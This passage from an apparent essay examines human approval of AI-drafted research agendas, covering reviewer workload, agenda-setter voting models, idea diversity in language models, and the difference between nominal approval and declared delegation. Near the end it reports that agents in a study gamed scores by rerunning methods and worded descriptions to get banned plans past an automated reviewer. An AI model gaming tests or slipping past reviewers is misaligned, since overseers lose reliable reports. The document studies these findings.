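The loop can also turn a shortage of time into a lack of understanding. Suppose a reviewer who still works in a field needs six hours to read a proposal properly, and one who has lost touch needs 60, mostly to relearn the field. In 80 hours a month, the first can read 13 proposals carefully and the second only one. The second reviewer could still understand a proposal in principle, but a laboratory with 200 proposals to judge will never give them the time. Once the last person who could read a proposal in six hours leaves, the laboratory may have no one who understands the work, even though the work is no harder than before.

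### Why experience does not correct the problem

People often recover from overconfidence by getting things wrong, but approvers of research seldom get such a clear lesson. A programmer learning Trio sees an error within seconds of running the code, while an approver may wait months or years for a project's results.

The results are also hard to interpret when they come, because good projects can fail and nobody sees how rejected projects would have turned out. By then the person who approved the project may have changed jobs, and the AI system that wrote the proposal may have been replaced several times.

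Even when outcomes are clear, it takes many decisions to detect a difference in judgment. In the earlier example, 93% of the proposals Reviewer A approved were good, compared with 80% of all proposals. To distinguish A's record from that of someone who approved everything, by the usual statistical standards, an observer would need to know whether each of about 50 approved projects was good. A person who approves one agenda a year won't approve that many in a career.

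This argument rests on how research works, because there seems to be no published measurement of how long approvers take to learn that an approval was a mistake. The delay surely varies. Selsam describes AI research as largely a game of improving a few carefully chosen proxy metrics, which gives quick feedback on small choices. But Selsam also says the work is still slowed by waiting for large experiments, interpreting ambiguous ones and deciding what to scale up, which are closer to the choices in an agenda.

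Even quick feedback may not teach approvers much if an AI system delivers it. An approver who reads an agent's summary of an experiment's results learns only what the agent included. If the agent also fixed the bugs and reran the failed attempts, the approver may never learn that the original plan was poor. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic control could "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the trend was beyond control.

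### Whether people get better at choosing goals

Losing skill in execution might not matter if people gain skill in choosing what to pursue. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most stopped when new languages did it for them. Several people Anthropic interviewed compared AI to this change, and some felt that AI had freed them to think about the product and its users. One pointed out that most engineers lost a deep understanding of how memory works after the earlier change.

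AI could also give people more practice at choosing. One Anthropic researcher described running many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches to a problem. An engineer said that a cycle of building, meeting and revising that used to take a couple of weeks could now fit into a session of a couple of hours. Someone who tries ten ideas in the time one used to take sees ten outcomes, and approvers lack that kind of feedback. OpenAI's data are also compatible with people still doing the choosing, since high-level planning made up only a tiny share of its agents' output.

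These observations show that people have a chance to improve at choosing goals, but not that anyone has improved. The closest measurement is of the models. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions in early 2026 when the researcher had gone off on a detour, showed several Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so the test is weak evidence of how well its researchers choose in general and no evidence of whether they are improving.

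But in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that with AI they less often broke a large problem into smaller parts before writing code, which is a small-scale version of setting an agenda. The paper leaves open whether that skill matters when directing AI. Engineers also reported reading less documentation and reviewing less of their colleagues' code, which casts doubt on the common prediction that reading code will replace writing it as the key skill. People may also hand the planning to AI. Between February and August 2025, the share of Anthropic's internal coding sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to about 10%.

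The comparison with programming languages is also weaker than it looks. Programmers can ignore how a language manages memory because it does so reliably and they have no claims to evaluate. A research proposal might include an estimate that six weeks and 500 chips will settle a question, and an approver needs some experience of running experiments to doubt it.

Heads of large laboratories are better evidence for the optimistic view, since many stopped doing experiments decades ago and still choose good problems. But they did experiments first, and they work with students and staff who still do them and can tell them when a plan won't work. Similarly, a senior engineer at Anthropic said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned software engineering "the hard way", and thought someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep growing. Another senior engineer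 was sad that junior colleagues now asked them fewer questions, but thought the juniors were getting better answers from Claude and learning faster.

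## Control over which proposals people see

An approver with plenty of time and deep knowledge of the field can still have little influence over an agenda, because they can choose only among the proposals that reach them. Political scientists have studied the same situation in votes where people accept or reject a proposal someone else wrote.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending, such as a school district's budget. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes an amount, and voters accept or reject it. They can't amend the proposal or propose an alternative. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or zero.

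### What a veto is worth

Suppose a committee would ideally spend 5 units of money on a research programme, and the proposer would ideally spend 9. The committee prefers the amount closer to 5 and accepts the proposal in a tie. If refusal leaves the programme with 0, the committee accepts 9, because 9 is four units from its ideal and 0 is five. If refusal leaves the programme with 4, the committee rejects anything above 6, so the proposer can get at most 6.

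| Spending if the committee refuses | Largest proposal it will accept | Result | Distance from the committee's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When the fallback is between 1 and 5, the committee ends up exactly as far from its ideal as if it had refused the proposal. The veto therefore guarantees the committee an outcome as good as the fallback, but no better.

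In a laboratory, the fallback is whatever staff and computers would do if the head rejected the plan. If rejecting an AI-drafted agenda would leave chips idle for a month, the head is near the top of the table and has reason to sign almost anything. A head whose existing projects can continue is near the bottom and has little to lose by refusing a mediocre plan.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without their consent, because a guaranteed minimum weakens the threat of ending up with nothing. By the same logic, a laboratory head who must approve everything before it runs may get worse agendas than one whose group has a standing budget.

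Oregon's school districts later provided a test. The law had tied each district's fallback budget to its 1916 spending, so by the 1980s the fallback was often little or nothing. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" raised it to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

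Rosenthal (2012) warns in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The model assumes a single vote and a setter who knows exactly what voters will accept. An AI system tuned to a laboratory's past approvals may nearly meet the second assumption, but the first usually fails because a laboratory head can send a plan back and ask for another.

Repeated proposals don't always help the people voting, though. Suppose three panel members each represent a field that receives 30 units, and a programme the proposer favors receives another 10. The proposer offers to cut the third field to nothing, give the other two one more unit each and put the rest into the favored programme. Two members gain, so the plan passes. The proposer then cuts the first field to nothing and gives one unit each to the second and third. Finally, the proposer cuts the second field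 to nothing and gives one unit each to the first and third. After three votes of two to one, the favored programme has 97 of the 100 units.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that a setter who can keep proposing gets her favorite outcome, whatever the initial fallback, even when voters look ahead to later proposals. The result holds under a condition that is met in problems of dividing money. It applies to voting bodies, and a setter can't lead a single approver with steady preferences step by step in the same way, because every change has to suit that one person.

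A competing proposal is the best protection for a single approver. If a second proposer wants to spend 3, the committee can take that instead of 9, and the first proposer has to move toward 5 to win. But if the second proposer wants to spend 8, the committee gets 8. So a laboratory that asks two AI systems for an agenda benefits from the second only to the extent that its proposals differ from the first's.

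### Where options disappear

The school superintendent in Romer and Rosenthal's model writes one proposal, whereas an AI system that generates, filters, ranks and summarizes research ideas makes thousands of smaller choices before anyone sees a proposal. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which announces its hypothesis-generating system, describes these steps. One agent proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature, and another groups similar ones to help keep the range broad. A third reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty. A fourth compares them in pairs in a tournament, and a fifth refines and combines the winners. A sixth writes the proposal that the scientist reviews. The company says the system can explore thousands of research directions.

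An idea can drop out at any of these steps. The reviewing agent may reject it, perhaps because little published work supports it, which is also true of many original ideas. It may lose to a safer idea in the tournament. The refining agent may merge it with a stronger idea and remove what made it different. The final write-up may leave it out. An idea that the first agent never generates is the hardest to notice, since even a complete log of the system's work wouldn't contain it.

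Small losses at each step add up. If a sound but unusual idea has a 70% chance of surviving each of four steps, it has a 24% chance of reaching the approver. Reviewer A in the earlier example, who approves 95% of the good proposals they see, would approve 23% of such ideas, and a reviewer with perfect judgment would approve only 24%. An approver's discrimination ratio doesn't measure this loss because it covers only the proposals they received.

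Ranking can effectively eliminate proposals even when the approver receives the whole list. The group of eight reviewers described earlier had time to read 13 of 200 proposals properly. If they start at the top of an AI system's ranking, the ranking determines which 187 are in practice rejected.

A summary can also change how the fallback looks. Suppose refusal would really leave 4 units, but the write-up or a persuasive rationale leads the committee to think it would leave 2. The committee then accepts 8, which is three units from its ideal, when refusing would have left it only one unit away. With accurate information, the committee could never end up worse off than if it had refused.

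All of this can happen without anyone trying to steer the outcome. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a superintendent who asks for too much may sincerely believe in the value of schools. An AI system can have the same effect without any aim. If all the plans it generates fall between 7 and 9, a committee with a fallback of 0 will choose 7 and never see a plan for 5.

### How varied AI-generated research ideas are

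Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They collected 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and used an AI system to extract each paper's main idea and find four to eight earlier papers it built on. They then gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked them to propose a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas, human and AI, into seven kinds of research gap and seven kinds of method. Its labels closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

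The models proposed connecting existing work more often than people did. The claim that separate lines of work needed joining was the starting point for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47% to 64% of the ideas from each model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. People more often changed one specific part of an existing method. When each idea was reduced to one sentence, "replace" was the main verb in 9.1% of the human ideas and in 0.9% of those from two of the models.

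Chen and colleagues also scored how evenly each source spread its ideas over the seven kinds of gap. Their scores are equivalent to about 6.1 equally common kinds for the human ideas and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models' ideas. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers moved their ideas further from the human pattern, as did letting them reason for longer. In one small model, the share of ideas about joining separate work rose from 50% to 71%.

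Part of the difference may come from the task. A model asked to find gaps across several papers is likely to suggest linking them, but the scientists who wrote the original papers were not given that task. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts, but all of them used the same kind of input. The human ideas also came from thousands of teams and had all passed peer review. The comparison is therefore useful for judging what a field would lose by taking its ideas from one model, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's ideas are narrower than those of one laboratory's staff.

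A laboratory could ask several models instead of one. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for hypotheses that would extend each one. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, compared with 3.6 when each came from a different model. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Mixing models widened the range by about a fifth to a quarter, far less than the number of models would suggest.

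But Bisht and colleagues had no human comparison, and ten scientists who read the same paper might also propose similar next steps. Their method follows *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the measuring software rates answers to the same question as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs of answers in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after correcting for this.

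When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but the rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. These unusual answers appeared under an ordinary prompt, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. A scientist who takes the first answer will usually get a common one.

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) tested how much prompting can diversify a model's ideas for fitness products. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten ideas each, then sorted the ideas by purpose, the need they met and the form of the product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's covered 89. When each session received a description of a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library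 funding, the model's ideas also covered 208. Descriptions of famous fitness entrepreneurs produced 164. The model covered more combinations than the people when it also drafted short titles and revised them to differ more from one another before writing out the ideas.

Their explanation is that each person knows a small and peculiar part of what there is to know, so people start from different places. Every session of a model starts from the same blend of everyone's writing, and giving it a description of an ordinary person changes that starting point. The problem may be growing. The first ideas from ten default sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. Ten identical ideas would have covered three.

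Product ideas are easier to vary than research plans, and Deng and colleagues mainly measured variety, which a laboratory could also increase by adding bad ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) is less encouraging. It found that prompting made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar. The results may differ because *IDEAFix* compared texts by similarity, which Deng and colleagues show can mislead. That method scored a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope as much more alike than two people's suggestions to eat more fruit.

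Whichever result applies to research, someone has to widen the range of ideas before the list of proposals is made. An approver who receives five hypotheses can't tell from reading them whether they came from one default session or a hundred varied ones.

### Whether people have always had this power

Human proposers and program staff have always limited what approvers see. Officials at funding agencies write the calls for proposals, staff screen applications, and senior scientists talk students out of projects. Bisht and colleagues accept that scientists are also biased and have career incentives to do safe, incremental work. An AI system may well show one laboratory more options than its own staff would have thought of.

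An unusual idea is more likely to be rejected everywhere if many organizations use the same AI filter. Suppose ten funders each have a screener who would drop a certain idea 80% of the time. If the screeners judge independently, the chance that all ten drop it is about 11%. If they all rely on one AI filter that gives them the same verdict, the chance is 80%. Human screeners share training and fashions, so their true figure lies somewhere in between. Google DeepMind developed Co-Scientist with researchers from over 100 institutions and has previewed a version with companies and the US National Laboratories, so one system could soon be screening ideas for many organizations that used to do it separately.

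Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) favor developing AI scientists but warn in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that research methods become less diverse when many groups query the same models. They expect the risk to grow if funders and journals also use AI carelessly to judge the results, because proposals may then win by resembling past work. Bisht and colleagues add that scientists' mistakes usually draw criticism from colleagues who think differently, and that asking another AI system is unlikely to provide the same criticism.

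The evidence that this is already happening is indirect. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while AI adoption narrowed the range of topics studied by 4.6%. They attribute the narrowing to AI tools drawing researchers toward questions with plenty of data. Similar suggestions would be a separate cause, though the two could reinforce each other.

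A student whose supervisor rejects a project still remembers it, and can complain, take it to another group or return to it ten years later. A hypothesis that loses in an AI tournament has no author to do this, and it may leave no record. Eren and Perez (2025), in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, want researchers to report how a system explored and re-ranked its ideas. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which AI systems would enter each hypothesis before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. As they describe it, the register would capture ideas that failed in testing but miss those that a filter discarded earlier.

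## Whether nominal approval matters if the AI chooses better

An AI system that filters the proposals people see may also choose better than they would. If it does, a person who overrules it will usually make the research worse. A laboratory head who signs everything unread could then get better results than one who reads each plan and sometimes refuses the wrong one. The case for deferring rests on four premises:

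- The AI system picks better projects than the approver would, by the standards the approver would apply if fully informed.
- The approver's refusals stop too many good projects to make up for the bad ones they catch.
- Careful review takes time that scientists could spend on research.
- Approval has no purpose except picking good projects.

If all four claims are true, the approver should sign. But the AI can choose better without the claim about refusals being true, because a weaker judge can still catch some of a stronger one's mistakes.

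### When a refusal still helps

Suppose that each good project the laboratory carries out is worth 1 to it, each bad one is worth −1, and each rejected proposal is worth 0. Reviewer A, from the earlier example, approves 95% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. The table shows the laboratory's total gain from 100 AI proposals if it approves them all and if it lets A decide.

| Share of proposals that are good | Approve everything | Reviewer A decides |
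|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 45 |
| 80% | 60 | 70 |
| 95% | 90 | 89 |

Reviewer A refuses 70% of bad proposals and 5% of good ones, so A's refusals help until about 93% of proposals are good, when good proposals outnumber bad ones by 14 to 1. A reviewer who refuses bad proposals only twice as often as good ones stops helping once two thirds of the proposals are good. The time spent reading proposals lowers these thresholds, but a tight budget raises them, because a laboratory that can fund only 13 of 200 proposals can replace a good project that A wrongly refused with another good one.

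Nobody seems to have measured how often AI-drafted agendas are good, or how reliably approvers reject the bad ones and not the good. The available evidence is about smaller choices.

### How well AI systems choose research

Anthropic tested models at moments when a researcher had gone off course, and another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the best model's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. In the same comparison at 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in ordinary work, the judge would prefer the best model's step more than half the time only if the researcher had gone off course in over two thirds of cases.

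The 20% figure also suggests that the judge didn't simply favor answers from Claude. But the judge had information about how each session turned out after the researcher's choice, while it had to predict the results of the model's suggestion because nobody carried it out.

AI agents did much better than people in an August 2026 comparison that defined success by a score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes groups of five Claude agents that trained small models to stop one of ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, saw how the model scored on several safety tests and tried again, for up to two days. For seven of the ten problems, 28 safety researchers also proposed methods, taking up to eight hours. The best AI method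 beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The size of the agents' lead depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic. The human researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it included some luck. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat the study as a direct comparison between people and AI.

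Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested whether human direction helped. They compared 30 runs that started from an expert researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both sets did about equally well. This is the best evidence so far that an expert's direction can add nothing measurable. However, the experts only suggested ways to raise a fixed score. Other people had already decided that these ten failures mattered and how to measure them, and those decisions are closer to setting an agenda.

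AI systems can also write competent plans for projects that people have chosen. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues report a study from Kavli IPMU, a research institute at the University of Tokyo, and its partners. Experts came up with eight projects. For each one, a researcher in the field wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. Four scientists scored all 32 plans without knowing who had written them. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

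The scientists preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but the average scores were level because a few human plans were thin. Two newer AI models scored the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones and preferred them in all eight projects. A laboratory that asks an AI system whether AI or people plan better could therefore get a different answer from one that asks scientists. The AI plans came from 2025 models, so they probably understate what current systems can do, but the study didn't test the choice of research question.

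*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that choice. The Princeton-led team took the main questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

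The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed closely resembled those the human authors had taken. They rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. An approver who saw only the opening proposals would have had good reason to approve them, but that approval wouldn't have covered the decisions that ruined the projects. When their own AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

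Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team acknowledge that they have a public position on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. The team saw the same failures when it repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it plans further tests with newer models. For now, the evidence that AI chooses better is strong when someone has already turned the goal into a score, but weak when the work includes choosing the goal or deciding when to abandon an approach.

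### How reliable human reviewers are

Deferring to the AI is justified if it chooses better than the people who would otherwise decide, and that may not be hard. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found that reviewers did not agree about the quality of the applications, in either their scores or their written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

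Part of the disagreement came from how reviewers used the scale. One of the researchers told Hamilton (2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*) that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers converted the same number of weaknesses into different scores. All the applications were good enough to win funding eventually, so the study can't show whether reviewers would agree that a poor application is poor.

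Discussion makes a panel look more reliable than it is. NIH slides on this research (2017) report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so one panel's consensus did not predict another's.

Conference reviewing is somewhat more consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Choosing reviewers more carefully might not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found mostly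 small effects on agreement from factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another.

When reviewers are unreliable, an AI system can more easily choose better than they do, but it is also harder to show that it has. Liu and colleagues' four reviewers often disagreed, so human and AI plans may have received nearly identical average scores partly because the reviewers couldn't tell good plans from mediocre ones. Settling the matter would require comparing results from completed projects, which few laboratories have done.

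### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

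Most of those experiments used older systems that made predictions and couldn't write text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the pattern matches the earlier one, even though the two sets of studies barely overlap.

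This supports deferring to the AI. If an AI system chooses better than its approver, an approver who intervenes like the people in these experiments will probably end up with worse decisions than one who signs everything. However, the researchers identified the better performer only by scoring the results after each experiment, while a laboratory has to decide whom to trust in advance, usually without a score. The results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues regard this as an idea to test, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

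### What a better predictor can still get wrong

Even an AI system that predicts results perfectly might not choose the right agenda, because the right agenda also depends on which results people want. Suppose a medical funder can support a treatment for a common, mild condition with a 60% chance of success or one for a rare, fatal disease with a 30% chance. The second is the better choice if the funder values its success more than twice as much. The AI system may be right about both probabilities, but the probabilities don't determine how much more it matters to save a life than to treat a mild condition.

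Human review matters even if the AI can learn the funder's values and describe them more consistently than the funder does. People often work out what they want by comparing real options, and a funder who signs a research agenda without reading it never makes that comparison. Public funders also get their priorities from laws and elected officials, and an accurate guess about what those officials would want doesn't give anyone the authority to spend the money.

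Deferring to the AI also makes mistakes less varied. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, and 95% of their methods for reducing power seeking used another. In its earlier project on weak supervisors, Anthropic gave each agent a different starting point to prevent such overlap.

Convergence did little harm where the agents got quick feedback, since on two problems they switched techniques once another scored better. Research agendas rarely get such feedback, so laboratories that follow the same AI system would share its mistakes, as funders with a common filter do. If the system picks the right one of two approaches 80% of the time, there is a 20% chance that nobody pursues the right one. Ten laboratories that judged independently would almost never all miss it, even if each were right only 70% of the time. Real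 laboratories are less independent than that, but a field may need only one of them to be right, so it can benefit from approvers who are individually worse than the AI.

The case for deferring also assumes that the AI system's goals match the approver's, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms is high congruence. The August study gives a reason to check that assumption. The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehavior, but in all ten cases the trained models scored lower on an instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A rule excluded methods that damaged a model's abilities, but these methods passed because the test was too small to distinguish such a drop from chance.

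The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning a method in hope of a luckier score. Monitors caught these cases, and none became a reported result. Such problems would be harder to find where nobody can write a clear test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even research agents that don't intend sabotage could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, because much of the work is hard to supervise.

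A laboratory can tell whether its AI system chooses well only by comparing the system's choices with results or with someone else's judgment. If approvers sign everything, the laboratory loses the second comparison. It may have had a good reason to defer at first, but it will be slow to notice if that reason no longer holds.

### Who relies on the signature

Approval also matters to people who rely on it for reasons other than picking good projects. In 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would forbid AI systems to replicate or upgrade themselves, or to create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published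 by FAR.AI, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

AI companies are already doing research that comes close to having only nominal human approval. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. People chose the tests and the rules, so they did more than approve the work.

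But a laboratory could meet the literal requirement of "approval" by having someone sign a training plan without judging it. An official who relied on that signature would believe that a person had been in a position to stop the work, and might see no need for another safeguard. Bodkin and colleagues argue that complying with the statement requires people who understand the AI's work and answer for it. A false safeguard does harm even if every plan turns out well, because the official has accepted a risk without knowing it.

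Nominal approval can also harm the signer, who may become what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when a system they hardly controlled fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the person nearest to it.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she points out that managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters and designers had built a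 control room that hid what was happening.

Someone approving a research agenda has more freedom than an operator in an emergency because they usually have days to decide. An approver who could have read the plan but chose not to deserves some of the blame. The comparison with the operator fits better when the approver has 24 minutes per proposal and knows that a refusal will leave expensive computers idle. If the project then goes wrong, the institution can replace the person who signed and keep the workload that made careful reading impossible.

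### Review, declared delegation and nominal approval

A laboratory that trusts its AI system to choose projects can say so openly instead of pretending that people choose them. It can state which kinds of projects the system chooses and up to what cost, and name the person who decided to allow this.

| | Substantive review | Declared delegation | Nominal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the projects | The approver, with the AI's advice | The AI, within stated limits | The AI |
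| What outsiders believe | A person judged each project, which is true | No person judged each project, which is true | A person judged each project, which is false |
| Human time per project | Hours | Almost none | Minutes |
| Who answers for a bad choice | The approver | The person who chose to delegate | The approver, who had little control |

If 95% of the AI's proposals are good, nominal approval and declared delegation each gain the laboratory 90 points in the earlier example. Reviewer A gains 89 and spends hundreds of hours on the reviews. Delegation is therefore better than review in these conditions, but that is no reason to add a signature that misleads people. If 80% are good, review gains ten points more than either alternative, before counting the reviewer's time, and the signature in nominal approval hides that shortfall.

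Some people might still defend the signature as a promise to take responsibility. The head of a large institute may sign hundreds of applications that colleagues wrote, and nobody supposes the head has judged the science in each. This is reasonable as long as everyone understands the convention, but then the head has openly delegated the judgement and is the named person who answers for the results.

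Another argument for nominal approval is that people who prepare proposals with AI may take more care if they think someone will read them. That works only until they notice that nothing is ever refused. It is also uncertain how an AI system would respond if it expected someone to read its proposal. In the August study, some of the agents that cheated worded their descriptions to get banned plans past the automated reviewer.

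A third defence of nominal approval is that the approver can still refuse in an emergency. Openly delegating the choice to the AI can preserve that right too, and in either case the right is of little use unless someone follows the work closely enough to know when to refuse.

The most direct argument for nominal approval is that only results matter and that openness would make them worse. Suppose a funder requires human approval, and a laboratory is sure that its AI system chooses better than its staff would but expects to lose the funding if it says so. Someone who cares only about the quality of the research could then favor signing unread. But the laboratory needs evidence for its confidence, and signing unread removes one of the few ways to test it. A laboratory with a much worse AI system could be just as confident and produce the same signatures, so the funder could not tell the two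 apart.

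## Arranging decisions so that people can judge them

An institution can help its approvers judge proposals by changing how many decisions reach them, what those decisions are about, when they see the AI's view and what happens if they say no. Telling approvers to be careful doesn't help a group that has 24 minutes for each proposal.

### Limiting how many proposals arrive

A cap on submissions deals directly with the shortage of time. Since September 25, 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, apart from training and conference grants. NIH (2025) justified the cap with evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which "may unfairly strain" its review processes. NIH also refuses to consider applications that AI has substantially developed, because it doesn't count them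 as the applicant's original ideas.

According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 submitted more than the six applications the cap allows. Even if they had averaged ten each and everyone else 1.5, the cap would have cut the total by about 3%. It stops one investigator with an AI tool from flooding a panel, but it leaves reviewers with nearly as much to read.

A limit on each person also doesn't stop the total from growing when more people apply. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, received 7,710 proposals for its latest Starting Grants, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) attributes the rise in applications partly to AI, which makes proposals quicker to write, and partly to new rules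 that admit researchers up to ten years after their doctorate instead of seven. The new rules can't fully explain the rise, because applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, also rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026.

Stricter limits on applications can meet resistance. On April 16, 2026, the ERC announced tighter rules on who could reapply after a rejection. Researchers protested, and 13 days later the ERC (2026) withdrew most of the changes, keeping wider restrictions only for grants to small teams. Its older rule still bars people from the next one or two rounds if their last proposal scored badly. That targets weak applications better than a flat cap does, but if a panel wrongly gives a proposal a low score, the applicant is also barred from later rounds.

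Funders can also reduce how much people have to read by letting AI reject applications. An AI system rejected half the applications to a British cybersecurity call before any person saw them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After a backlash, CRANE, the organization handling the applications, promised to look at all of them again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

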